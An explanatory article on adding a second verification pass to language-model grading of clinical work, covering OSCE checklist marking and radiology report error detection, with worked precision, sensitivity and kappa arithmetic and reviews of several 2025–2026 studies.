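# Second-pass checking of language-model grades in clinical assessment

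## What a second check does to an automated clinical grade

Automated clinical grading is the use of software, now mostly large language models, to judge clinical work against a standard. The work may be a medical student's interview with a patient, a radiologist's report on a scan, a doctor's note after a consultation, or a chatbot's answer to a health question. Models make mistakes at this, and a common remedy is a second pass, in which a verifier re-judges some or all of the first-pass verdicts. The verifier may be another model, a set of fixed rules or a clinician. A second pass can make the grades better or worse, and a short calculation shows which.

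### What the first pass returns

Medical schools test practical skills with the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. A student sees an actor who plays a patient, and an examiner marks a checklist of items, such as whether the student asked when the pain began or asked about allergies. OSCEs are expensive to run, and examiners differ in strictness, which in some settings accounts for up to 29% of the variation in scores, as Zhang, Daniels and colleagues note in *AI for Clinical Competency Assessment* (2026), a review of 21 studies of software that plays the patient. A model that grades an OSCE receives the transcript and the checklist and returns a verdict on each item. One system in the review gives a yes or no for each of 45 topics the student should have raised. Another gives "present", "absent" or "unknown", with an excerpt from the conversation as evidence.

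With radiology reports and clinical notes, the model usually looks for errors, such as a mass described on the left in one paragraph and on the right in another. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, that names each suspected error and gives a reason for it. A human reviewer then accepts or rejects each suggestion with a click.

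There are two main ways to grade chatbot answers. One is to check the answer against a list of criteria. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations from OpenAI, comes with criteria written by physicians, which a model judge (a language model instructed to grade against a rubric) checks one at a time. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used this grader on mental-health conversations in *HealthBench-Psych*. Each call to the judge returns an explanation and a true-or-false field named "criteria_met". The judge's instructions, which *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reproduces for a Japanese version of the benchmark, require "false" if any part of a multi-part criterion is unmet. The other way is to split the answer into single factual claims and check each one. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) did this for cardiology in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology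 Guidelines*. Their model compares each claim with passages from the guidelines and labels it supported, refuted or unverifiable, citing a passage and giving a one-line rationale.

Whatever the format, nearly every verdict is effectively a yes or a no on one item. Even a middle label is treated as one or the other when the system decides what to do with the item. The cardiology system, for example, acts only on refuted claims, so it lets unverifiable claims through with the supported ones. We can therefore treat a grader like a medical test and use the mathematics that doctors already use for tests.

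### Undeserved credit and false alarms

The term "false positive" can be confusing because what counts as positive depends on what the grader is looking for. On a checklist, a false positive is an undeserved point, such as credit for asking about allergies when the student never did. In a search for errors, it is a false alarm, where the model marks a mistake in a report that has none.

The same grading tool can both give undeserved credit and raise false alarms. HealthBench criteria carry positive or negative points, with negative points for things a good answer should avoid. Wrongly marking a criterion "true" gives the chatbot undeserved credit if the criterion is positive and raises a false alarm if it is negative.

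A stricter second check reduces undeserved credits but raises more false alarms about sound work. Suppose a school tells its verifier to withdraw every credit that lacks clear evidence in the transcript. Undeserved credits will fall, but some students who did ask about allergies, in an odd phrasing, will also lose the mark, and their feedback sheets will list an omission that never happened. Reporting only that the check "cut false positives" leaves out these wrongly withdrawn credits.

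In *Complementary Error Patterns Between Human Evaluators and GPT-4o*, Park, Choi and Lee (2026) had instructors and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, grade videos of people practising chest compressions on a manikin with built-in sensors. The instructors passed many compressions that the sensors showed to be inadequate. The model, prompted to grade strictly, failed most of the people whose compression depth and chest recoil were adequate.

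Language models can grade too generously or too harshly. In one study in the review by Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT gave students an average of 24 to 28 points out of 30 for breaking bad news, depending on the prompt, while faculty gave about 17. In a cardiology station, GPT-4's marks were about 3.5 points lower than the experts'. According to *Benefits of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Clinical Record Rubric Evaluation*, this was because the model applied the checklist literally and did not accept other valid wordings. A school therefore has to find out which mistakes its grader makes before it can choose a check for them.

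### Where the second pass looks

The design that needs the least checking sends only positive verdicts to the verifier, which keeps or withdraws each one. Kim and colleagues do this with suspected errors in radiology reports. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) does it with clinical notes. There, a positive verdict means that the first pass could not find a fact in the note, and the verifier looks for it again. Doctors call this serial testing. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call the rule AND, or "believe the negative". The final result is positive only if both tests are positive. Under the opposite rule, OR, one positive result is enough.

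A verifier can instead re-judge every grade. It can then restore credit as well as withdraw it, so it can catch wrongly denied credit, which a check on positives alone would miss. This requires a full second grading, and the verifier may wrongly overturn a correct "no" from the first pass.

Another approach has two graders score every item without seeing each other's verdicts. The score stands if they agree; otherwise, one or more experts make a final ruling, called adjudication. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transcript-based large language model scoring as a low-cost second rater*, tried this with an examiner and a model, and the experts had to review only about a tenth of the items.

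Finally, a system can use a second reading only when the first grader's confidence is low. The medical counterpart in the review by Fanshawe and colleagues is "believe the extreme", where only patients with an indeterminate first result take the second test. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes one such method, Trust-or-Escalate, which uses a model's confidence to decide when to bring in a human. This method saves the most labour when confidence tracks correctness, but no human reviews the mistakes a model makes with high confidence.

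### The arithmetic of checking positives

A first pass grades N items, of which a share p (the prevalence) are true cases. On a checklist, the true cases are the steps the student performed, and in a search for errors, they are the reports that contain one. The first pass marks as positive a share s of the true cases (its sensitivity) and a share f of the other items (its false-positive rate). It therefore produces Nps correct positives and N(1 − p)f wrong ones.

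Now a verifier goes through the positives. It keeps each right one with probability a and each wrong one with probability b, so Npsa right positives and N(1 − p)fb wrong ones survive. Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are right. Dividing the right ones by the total, N cancels:

precision = psa / (psa + (1 − p)fb)

Sensitivity is the share of all true cases that end up with a positive verdict. There were Np of them, so:

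sensitivity = sa

In the second formula, a is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so sa can never be larger than s. The verifier checks only the cases that the first pass flagged, so however good it is, it cannot recover a true case that the first pass missed. For this reason, *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, on testing for neglected tropical diseases, describes putting a highly sensitive test first and a highly specific one after it. The same order suits a grader whose verifier checks only flagged cases, so the first pass should err on the side of flagging.

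Precision is easier to improve. Before the check there are ps/((1 − p)f) right positives for every wrong one, and the check multiplies that ratio by a/b. Precision therefore rises whenever the verifier is even slightly more likely to keep a right verdict than a wrong one. Fanshawe and colleagues report the same tendency for medical tests under the AND rule, but warn that it can fail when the two tests' results are highly correlated.

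The second check can raise precision without reducing the total number of mistakes. It removes N(1 − p)f(1 − b) wrong positives and creates Nps(1 − a) new misses, so the total falls only if the first number is larger than the second. That condition can be much harder to meet than the one for higher precision.

### A checklist with 1,000 items

Suppose students performed 700 of the 1,000 steps on a set of checklists. The first pass credits 665 of those 700 steps and 60 of the 300 that students did not perform. It therefore makes 35 misses and gives 60 undeserved credits, for a total of 95 errors. In the notation above, p is 0.7, s is 0.95 and f is 0.2.

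A verifier now re-judges the 725 credits. It withdraws 45 of the 60 undeserved credits and mistakenly withdraws 20 deserved ones. That leaves 15 undeserved credits and 55 performed steps without credit, or 70 errors in all. A verifier that shares most of the first grader's mistakes would withdraw the same 20 deserved credits but only 10 of the undeserved ones, leaving 105 errors.

| | First pass alone | Verifier that catches 45 of 60 | Verifier that catches 10 of 60 |
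|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved credits | 665 | 645 | 645 |
| Undeserved credits | 60 | 15 | 50 |
| Performed steps without credit | 35 | 55 | 55 |
| Total errors | 95 | 70 | 105 |
| Precision | 91.7% | 97.7% | 92.8% |
| Sensitivity | 95.0% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

The last column is the most worrying because precision rose by a percentage point while the grading got worse. A developer who reported only precision could present this verifier as an improvement.

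The first pass gave about eleven deserved credits for every undeserved one, so a verifier must be about eleven times as likely to withdraw an undeserved credit as a deserved one just to withdraw equal numbers of each. The better verifier here is about 25 times as likely, and the worse one is between five and six times as likely.

The same verifier would look far better where most flags are wrong. Kim and colleagues point out that if 1% of radiology reports contain an error, even a highly sensitive model that correctly clears 90% of the sound reports raises about ten false alarms for each true error. Even a mediocre check on those flags will usually reduce the number of mistaken grades, because there are so few correct flags to lose. But it may dismiss a real error that mattered more than all the false alarms together.

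A simple total of mistakes ignores how serious each one is. The worse verifier in the table removed 10 undeserved credits and 20 deserved ones. A school could defend using that verifier if it thought that crediting an unperformed step was more than twice as bad as denying credit for a performed one. That might well be right for a safety step in a licensing examination, but it probably isn't for practice feedback.

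If the better verifier re-judges everything, it also checks the 275 items that got no credit, which consist of 35 misses and 240 correct refusals. If it restores credit to 20 of the misses and wrongly credits 5% of the refusals (12 items), total errors fall from 70 to 62. The gain is modest because the correct refusals outnumber the misses by about seven to one.

### When both passes make the same mistake

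The two verifiers in the example differ only in how often they repeat the first grader's undeserved credits. A mistake that both passes make on the same item is a shared error. It is worse than an ordinary mistake in that the agreement between the passes looks like confirmation.

In the formulas, shared errors show up as a high value of b. Rates measured by testing a verifier on a random set of items can be used in the formulas only if the two passes err independently. The verifier sees only items that already have a positive verdict, and the wrong ones among them are those that misled the first grader. Statisticians call the problem conditional dependence. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that, with positive dependence, the second test is more sensitive among patients who tested positive the first time and less sensitive among those who tested negative. Similarly,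 a verifier that resembles the first grader will tend to keep both deserved and undeserved credits, and it will be poor at finding missed credits if it also checks negative verdicts.

Language models seem to share errors. Kohli found that, on tests of everyday inference, a panel of nine models carried about as much information as two independent votes.

Two-grader designs also miss mistakes that both graders make, because only disagreements go to the experts. If a second grader marked the 1,000 items with the same error rates as the first but independent mistakes, the two would disagree on about 160 items and make the same mistake on about 14. Assuming the experts always rule correctly, about 14 of the original 95 errors would remain. If the second grader instead repeated half of the first one's mistakes, nearly 50 would remain.

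### How to measure a check

Each of these counts needs a reference standard, the set of verdicts that researchers treat as correct. Park and colleagues used sensors, but the standard usually comes from a panel of clinicians, and then it matters what the clinicians can see. Someone who reads "supported" beside a plausible rationale may drift into agreeing with it. Blind review avoids this by hiding the earlier verdicts, but the reviewers and the model can still miss the same evidence. If both work from a transcript, neither can see a gesture that the transcript left out. Feng and colleagues therefore want a reference that does not depend on transcripts before anyone concludes that a model can replace a second human rater.

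Researchers often summarise the comparison between two graders with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would give. If the graders agree on a share P of the items, and would agree on a share E by chance given how often each says yes, then:

kappa = (P − E) / (1 − E)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the worked example, the first pass agrees with the truth on 905 of 1,000 items. It gives credit on 72.5% of items, and 70% deserve it, so chance agreement is 0.725 × 0.7 + 0.275 × 0.3, or 0.59, and kappa is 0.77. The better verifier raises kappa to 0.84. The worse one lowers it to 0.75, showing damage that was not visible in precision.

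When nearly all the answers are the same, chance agreement is so high that a little disagreement lowers kappa sharply. Two graders who each credit half the items and agree on 92% of them have a kappa of 0.84. If each credits 95% of the items, the same 92% agreement gives 0.16. A low kappa on a checklist that almost everyone passes may therefore be weak evidence about the graders. For this reason, Flathers and colleagues used Gwet's AC1 instead when their clinicians reviewed a model's selection of mental-health conversations. The model had marked 641 conversations as relevant or borderline, and the clinicians judged 587 of them relevant, about nine in ten.

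Kappa between two passes cannot reveal an error that both make, because it counts as agreement. Reviewing every flagged item measures the first pass's precision but not its sensitivity, because the misses are all among the unflagged items. To find them, someone has to check items that nobody has questioned. Masimov and colleagues gave a clinician a sample of claims that their system had accepted. Feng and colleagues had experts re-mark a sample of scores on which examiner and model agreed. Flathers and colleagues mixed conversations that a model had screened out into the set their clinicians were reviewing.

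Such a sample works well when misses are common. In the checklist example, 35 of the 275 uncredited items are misses, so a reviewer who re-marks 100 of the 275 should find about 13 misses. A sample of that size often misses rare errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 radiology reports contain an error, and the first pass finds 8 of them while wrongly flagging a tenth of the error-free reports. Two errors are then left among 893 unflagged reports, and a reviewer who reads 100 of those will find neither about four times in five.

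## False alarms in radiology report checking

When few radiology reports contain an error, most of a proofreading model's alarms can be false. In an earlier experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, GPT-4 checked 10,000 real reports and raised about 15 false alarms for every true error. Their own 2026 study tested whether splitting the work into steps would lower that ratio.

### Three pipelines, 1,000 reports

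The reports came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, with 250 each from X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. Kim and colleagues excluded reports that physicians had already marked as erroneous and looked only for errors detectable from the text alone. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, lists the errors found. One CT report places a new lung nodule in the left lower lobe in its findings section but in the left upper lobe in its impression, the summary at the end.

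All three pipelines used o3, an OpenAI reasoning model since surpassed by newer ones. In the first, o3 processed the whole report under a single prompt to find errors and filter out false alarms. The second added a much cheaper model, GPT-4.1-nano, to reduce each report to its findings and impression before o3 processed it. The third kept this extraction step but used one o3 call to propose an error and a separate call to judge whether it was real. The verifier was instructed to confirm an error only if every trained radiologist would agree that the statement was wrong, and to ignore disagreements about what belongs in the impression.

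Two physicians screened every flagged report, and two radiologists then made the final decision. In a practice round on 50 other reports, the reviewers agreed on 47. The review was not blind, because the reviewers were judging the model's alerts. However, they rejected most of the alerts, so they are very unlikely to have been deferring to the model.

| Pipeline | True errors | False alarms | Reports for human review | Precision | Model cost per 1,000 reports |
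|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 12 | 179 | 191 | 6.3% | $9.72 |
| Extraction, then one prompt | 13 | 151 | 164 | 7.9% | $6.85 |
| Extraction, detection, separate check | 14 | 74 | 88 | 15.9% | $5.57 |

The number of reports a person had to read fell by more than half, from a starting figure of 192 given in the paper's abstract. This reduction matters much more than the model fees. Kim and colleagues price a radiologist's time at $4.74 a minute. If each flagged report takes a minute, finding one true error costs about $76 with the first pipeline and $30 with the third. The real saving may be smaller, because the remaining alarms are harder to judge and could take longer.

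### What disappeared and what stayed

In one false alarm, a pelvic scan report listed "no masses or fluid collections" in the low pelvis and, elsewhere, metastases in the pelvic bones. The first two pipelines treated this as a contradiction, though one statement is about the pelvic cavity and the other is about bone. Another report described a liver with normal morphology and numerous lesions, which also sounds contradictory, but "morphology" here means the organ's overall shape. The third pipeline flagged neither report.

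Two radiologists sorted 30 false alarms from each pipeline by type. In the third pipeline, 16 of the 30 (53%) were equivalent rephrasings, where o3 replaced acceptable wording with another term and reported the original as an error. Another 13 (43%) were reported discrepancies that the text did not support. The last one came from the extraction step.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the verifier removed structural mistakes, such as comparing statements about different parts of the body, and left the cases that need clinical judgement. Their counts don't fit this conclusion well. Only 2 of the 30 false alarms sampled from the second pipeline were structural mismatches, which scales up to about 10 of its 151, but the third pipeline raised 77 fewer false alarms than the second. Even if the small sample understated the structural mistakes threefold, most of the alarms that disappeared must have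 been rephrasings and unsupported discrepancies. The third pipeline seems to have raised fewer alarms of every kind, and the mix hardly changed.

### Did the verifier do it?

The third pipeline found 14 true errors against the second's 13, including an ultrasound error that the second had missed. A verifier that only re-examines flags can't add new ones, so something must have changed before the verifier ran.

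The most likely candidate is the detection prompt. According to the token counts in the preprint, the average input to each detection call fell from 576 tokens (words or parts of words) in the second pipeline to 369 in the third, although the reports were the same. The drop was also about 200 tokens in the two smaller test sets. Presumably the instructions about false alarms moved from the detection prompt to the verifier's. So the third pipeline differed from the second in two ways, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

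A bigger problem is that Kim and colleagues report the same number of verifier runs as reports sent on to human review, with 88 of each for the MIMIC-III reports and 15 and 19 in the other test sets. Taken at face value, this means that the verifier rejected nothing and the whole improvement came from the new detection prompt. But the paper describes the verifier reclassifying acceptable statements that an earlier step had flagged. Perhaps the logs kept only the calls that confirmed an error. The most important number missing from the study is a count of candidates before and after the verifier, which would settle the matter.

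The drop from 151 false alarms to 74 is still real, but it is weak evidence for a separate second pass. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review by Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026), cites the rise in precision from 6.3% to 15.9% as an example of a chain of specialised checks outperforming a single call. The study it cites shows that one chain outperformed one call, but not which step in the chain was responsible.

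The choice of model mattered about as much as the pipeline's design. When Kim and colleagues ran the third pipeline with o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, precision dropped to 8.1%, roughly what o3 achieved with extraction and a single prompt.

### How many errors did it miss?

In the study by Kim and colleagues, reviewers read only the reports that a pipeline had flagged. Nobody checked a sample of the others, so the number of missed errors is unknown. The paper therefore gives detected errors per 1,000 reports and not sensitivity.

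The paper reports that precision rose "without compromising error detection capability", because the three pipelines found similar numbers of errors. The third pipeline found every error that the second had found, but there were only 13. A pipeline that lost one true error in ten on average would still keep all 13 about a quarter of the time. The statistical tests showed no significant difference in detection, but with so few errors they were very unlikely to show one even if it existed.

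Kim and colleagues also ran the three pipelines on 300 chest X-ray reports from each of two public collections, CheXpert and Open-i, but these smaller test sets add little evidence. Every pipeline found two true errors in each set. On CheXpert, false alarms fell from 25 with the first pipeline to 19 with the second and 13 with the third. On Open-i, they rose from 22 to 41 with the second pipeline, which added the extraction step, then fell to 17 with the third. The third pipeline had the highest precision on both sets, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues write in the abstract that external validation "confirmed similar improvements", which is too strong for results that only pointed in the same direction.

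### Why most alarms were still false

Of the third pipeline's 88 alarms, 74 (84%) were false, partly because errors were rare. If there were no errors beyond the 14 known ones, the pipeline wrongly flagged only 7.5% of the 986 sound reports, but these still far outnumbered the 14 true alarms. For at least half its alarms to be right, it would have had to flag no more than 14 sound reports, or 1.4%.

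Two other studies of real reports, neither of which used a second pass, show how much the error rate matters. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, ran DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, once over 800 emergency reports. It flagged 207, and senior radiologists confirmed 117 of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, ran Alibaba's Qwen3 over 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming.

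| Study | Reports with errors, per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 sound reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, second pipeline | 14 | 153 | 7.9% |
| Kim and colleagues, third pipeline | 14 | 75 | 15.9% |
| Shen and colleagues | 146 | 132 | 56.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 46 | about 5 | 90% |

The error rates in the rows for Kim and Shen are minimums because they were calculated as if every unflagged report were free of errors. On that assumption, DeepSeek-R1 flagged error-free reports nearly twice as often as Kim's third pipeline did, but its precision was more than three times as high because errors were about ten times as common in the reports it checked.

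Some of that gap comes from what each study counted as an error. Nearly half of the errors that Shen and colleagues confirmed were omissions, such as a finding that the impression left out. Kim's verifier was instructed to ignore disputes about what the impression should include, and Kim's reviewers counted typing mistakes as false alarms. The same flag could therefore count as a true error in one study and a false alarm in another. Shen's reviewers also judged 17 of their 90 false alarms potentially useful, for instance because they would have made an impression clearer.

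Precision also depends on when the checker runs. According to Shen's methods section, senior staff had not yet verified the 800 reports. Kim and colleagues also imagine their system checking drafts before a radiologist signs them, but they tested it on stored reports from which they had removed the known errors. Drafts probably contain more mistakes than these, so precision in use could be higher than 16%.

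Low prevalence does not fully explain the false alarms, though. If only 14 reports in 1,000 contained an error, a checker with the error rates that Wang and colleagues report would still be right about seven in ten of the reports it flagged. It would not need a verifier to do this, because it hardly ever flags a sound report. Wang's study could also measure misses because two senior radiologists labelled every report without seeing the model's output. Qwen3 found 99% of the reports with errors.

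Such good results need a closer look. Wang and colleagues counted punctuation and numbering mistakes, on which the model was almost perfect. Its precision was 75% on contradictions between findings and impression, the closest match to Kim's errors. The model also agreed with the final labels better than the two radiologists had agreed with each other before discussing their differences (0.94 against 0.79 on equivalent measures). Its accuracy was 96% on the 10,000 reports used to choose Qwen3 from five candidates, but a checker that flagged nothing would have scored about 95%. The model also did well at a second hospital, but the same two radiologists labelled those reports, so a different panel should repeat the test.

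### Narrower checks

Second checks on real reports may work better when they look for a single kind of mistake. Yi and colleagues describe a comparison on 898 reports flagged for confusing left and right. A commercial language tool was right about only 36% of them. A generative model judged 97.4% correctly from the text alone, and 98.3% when also given the images. Left and right are definite terms that a checker can compare, whereas most of Kim's remaining false alarms depended on whether two phrases mean the same thing to a radiologist.

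In *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach*, Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025) combined fixed rules with GPT-4o to look for laterality errors in reports that cover several X-ray studies at once. According to Yi, 1.47% of these combined reports contained such an error, compared with 0.57% of simple reports. Weng and colleagues also found that performance differed markedly between real reports and artificial test sets.

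### Tests with inserted errors

Real errors are scarce, so many researchers insert mistakes into sound reports and count how many a model finds. *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* used 120 reports with 397 inserted errors, more than three per report, whereas Kim's reviewers confirmed 14 errors in 1,000 reports. Sensitivity is easy to measure in these tests because the researchers know where every inserted error is, but the measured precision depends on how many errors they inserted.

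Shen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 with the same prompt on two sets of reports. Its precision was 91.5% on 100 test reports, half of them with inserted errors, but 56.5% on the 800 real reports. The share of reports with false alarms also rose, from 5% to 11%, so the lower error rate in the real reports can't explain the whole drop in precision. One likely reason is that three readers had proofread the test reports before anyone inserted errors, which would have removed much of the untidy wording that sets off false alarms in ordinary work.

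In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) took 200 reports from MIMIC-III, the database Kim and colleagues used, and inserted errors into 100 of them. DeepSeek-R1 found 94% of the errors and had a false-positive rate of 5%. When half the reports contain errors, as in this test set, about 19 of every 20 alarms would be right. With 14 errors per 1,000 reports, the same rates would give about 13 true alarms and 49 false ones, for a precision of 21%, not far above what Kim and colleagues got.

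Inserted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. The same model found 83% of the errors that radiologists had made in routine work on Chinese reports. This is only weak evidence, because the two sets of reports also differ in language. Zhou and colleagues had also excluded controversial reports and those whose errors could be verified only by looking at the images again, so even their real errors are more clear-cut than those a hospital would see.

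A test made up entirely of faulty reports can't measure false alarms, because a model that flagged every report would score 100%. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, using four faulty versions of each of 256 reports. GPT-4.1 detected an error in 66.5% of the 1,024 versions, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, in 54.0%. Both did worst on physical impossibilities such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. In MRI reports, GPT-4.1 caught only about a third of these.

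## Marking student clinical examinations with a model and an examiner

The text of a radiology report contains almost everything a model needs to check its wording. An OSCE is a live event in which students interview an actor playing a patient. The examiner marks the checklist during the interview and can't replay a question, whereas a model usually grades the transcript afterwards.

Medical educators call strict examiners hawks and lenient ones doves, as Meldrum (2025) explains in *Hawks, doves and ornithological aspirations*. An examiner's strictness can decide whether a student passes. *Leveraging feedback mechanisms to improve the quality of objective structured clinical examinations* (2025) cites a study in which up to 16% of pass/fail decisions changed with a different group of examiners. A second examiner for every student would help, but Feng and colleagues estimate it would roughly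 double the faculty's workload. They tested a model as the second examiner instead.

### How well models mark on a single pass

Models are now good at telling whether a student asked a particular question. In *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and a physician mark 12 interviews about chest pain. Each model agreed with the physician at a kappa of 0.89 on 55 history-taking items. On 19 items about the student's diagnosis, plan and counselling, kappa fell to 0.62 for ChatGPT and 0.64 for Gemini. Conditions were also unusually good, because a physician typed the transcripts, a second physician checked them, and the researchers removed any statement in which the actor got the case wrong.

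Results are weaker in ordinary teaching. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with ten faculty members on 92 spoken interviews with a simulated patient. The study measured agreement on numerical scores with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), where 1 is perfect agreement. This form of the ICC falls when two graders rank students differently or when one is stricter than the other. The ICC was 0.54 for gathering information and only 0.29 for communication.

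The ICC was low partly because nearly all the students did well, and it drops when scores are close together. Gao and colleagues estimate that the ICC for total scores would rise from 0.51 to about 0.72 in a more varied group. The faculty also differed in how strictly they marked. These differences accounted for 37% of the variation in total marks that the model's scores and the choice of case did not explain, and for 52% of the equivalent variation in communication marks.

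Broad ratings are harder still. *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators* (Hirosawa, 2026) compared ratings of 40 Japanese interview transcripts on six skills, each scored from 1 to 6. Two educators' agreed ratings averaged 5.2, against 4.1 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.2. The intraclass correlation (ICC) with the educators was 0.22 for Gemini and 0.04 for GPT-5.2. But the ICC between the two educators was only 0.14 before they discussed their ratings, so the standard itself was unstable. Gemini ranked the residents in a fairly similar order to the educators (a rank correlation of 0.62), which suggests that much of its disagreement came from stricter scoring.

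The best recent result for communication comes from Hasan, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment*. GPT-5.4 rated how well clinicians empowered patients, spoke explicitly and showed empathy. Its ICC with the average of five human ratings was 0.75, while each human's ICC with the average of the other four was between 0.60 and 0.78. The comparison slightly favours the model, because Hasan and colleagues picked it from ten candidates using the same ratings, and because an average of five humans is a steadier target than an average of four. GPT-5.4 was weak on explicitness, with a correlation of 0.43.

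With written answers, agreement with human graders can depend heavily on the choice of model. Sidali, Soret and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, had six models grade 902 answers from French medical students. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.88 to 0.90 against the majority of three human graders, close to the 0.90 to 0.92 between pairs of humans. GPT-4o scored about 0.3. Four of the five questions on which the humans agreed least were also among those on which the two best models did worst. A model used as a second grader may therefore be least reliable on the questions where an examiner most needs a second grader.

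Running the same model again is a poor substitute for a second grader. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) ran four models five times each on 122 student case summaries. Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost identical scores every time, but even with its best prompt it matched the experts on only 71% of scores. The most accurate model, Mistral Large, reached 77%. *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews*, by Geathers, Hicke and colleagues (2025), found the same pattern in older models. GPT-4o's repeatability was 0.98 out of 1, but the four models tested matched the experts' score exactly on only 27% to 44% of items on average.

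Those two experiments set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Ordinary chatbot settings can produce much less stable marks. In *Evaluating the Pediatric Behavior Guidance of Students Based on Actual Clinical Transcripts*, Dhillon, Lee and Hu (2026) had each of two ChatGPT versions score 40 dental appointments three times. The free version gave the same total all three times for 18% of appointments, and the paid version did so for 10%. The highest and lowest totals for an appointment differed by an average of 1.7 points out of 15 with the free version and 2.9 with the paid version.

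### An examiner and a model on 8,405 items

Feng and colleagues used 240 transcripts from a final examination in history-taking. The transcripts covered six cases and 8,405 checklist items, about 35 per student. The examiner had scored each item on the day, and a DeepSeek model scored it independently from the transcript. The two scores matched on 7,523 items (89.5%), which the workflow accepted automatically. The other 882 went to three experts, who could see neither score.

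At least two of the three experts agreed on 818 of the disputed items, and their majority score became the reference standard. The items were hard even for specialists, and agreement among the three was only moderate, with a Fleiss kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.45. Some items must have allowed partial marks, because three experts choosing only between yes and no would always produce a majority.

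The model had given the score chosen by most of the experts on 65.5% of the 818 items, the examiner had on 27.9%, and neither had on the remaining 6.6%. The model's scores were also closer to the experts', with an average error of 0.37 points compared with 0.75 for the examiner. A lightweight commercial model and an open-weight model running on local computers did less well, matching the experts on 49.9% and 50.6% of items respectively.

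The examiners tended to be too generous. Of the disputed items that the experts marked zero, the model had also given zero on 69.3%, but the examiners had done so on only 26.1%.

### Why the gap looks so large

These rates apply only to disputed items, so the 28% is not the examiners' accuracy across all their marks. The experts never saw the easy items, which both graders marked correctly. At most one grader can be right on a disputed item, so a high rate for one means a low rate for the other. Suppose one grader marks 98% of yes-or-no items correctly and another 96%, with unrelated errors. They will disagree on about 6% of items, and on those the first will be right about twice as often as the second.

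The same selection affects the figures for zeros. The disputed pool excludes items that both the examiner and the model marked zero, so the examiner's rate on all items that deserved zero must be higher than 26.1%, possibly much higher.

An estimate for the whole examination must also include the accepted items. The experts also re-marked a sample of those items, and their results imply that about 70 of the 7,523 accepted scores were wrong.

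| | Items | Model correct | Examiner correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted because the scores agreed | 7,523 | about 7,453 | about 7,453 |
| Disputed, with an expert majority | 818 | 536 | 228 |
| Total | 8,341 | about 7,989 (96%) | about 7,681 (92%) |

The gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to about 4. The model still made about half as many errors as the examiner, roughly 350 compared with 660.

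Small error rates add up over 35 items. The experts' corrections changed the grade bands of 29.2% of the 240 students (about 70) when the bands were based on the examiner's scores, and 19.2% (about 46) when they were based on the model's. A school that replaced the examiner with this model would therefore still have put nearly one student in five in a different band from the one the experts' corrections implied.

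Sending only the disputed items to experts takes less work than having them review every item, but the workflow still adds work for a school that now relies on one examiner. Three experts scoring 882 items give 2,646 extra verdicts, or 11 per student. A single expert would give fewer than four per student.

### Errors that both graders made

Blinded experts confirmed 99.1% of the 752 accepted scores they re-marked, so about seven were wrong. At that error rate, all 7,523 accepted scores would contain about 70 shared errors. Because this estimate is based on only about seven errors, the true total could plausibly be from about 30 to 145.

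The disagreements exposed 590 examiner errors and missed 70, which is fewer than one for every three students. By the experts' standard, the workflow caught about nine in ten of the examiner's known errors.

The two graders' errors were still far from independent. Both were wrong on the 70 or so accepted items and on another 54 disputed items where neither matched the experts, about 124 in total. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 28. Some items are harder to mark than others, and a workflow that relies on disagreement to catch errors works worst on those.

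This estimate also counts only shared errors that the experts could recognise from the transcript.

### When the experts read what the model read

The examiner saw and heard the interview, but the experts and the model judged it from the transcript. If a student touched her own jaw and asked, "Does it ever go up here?", and the patient nodded, the examiner would give credit for asking whether the pain spreads. The transcript would contain a vague question and no answer, so the model would give zero, and the experts might well do the same. The examiner's score would then be counted as lenient and the model's as correct.

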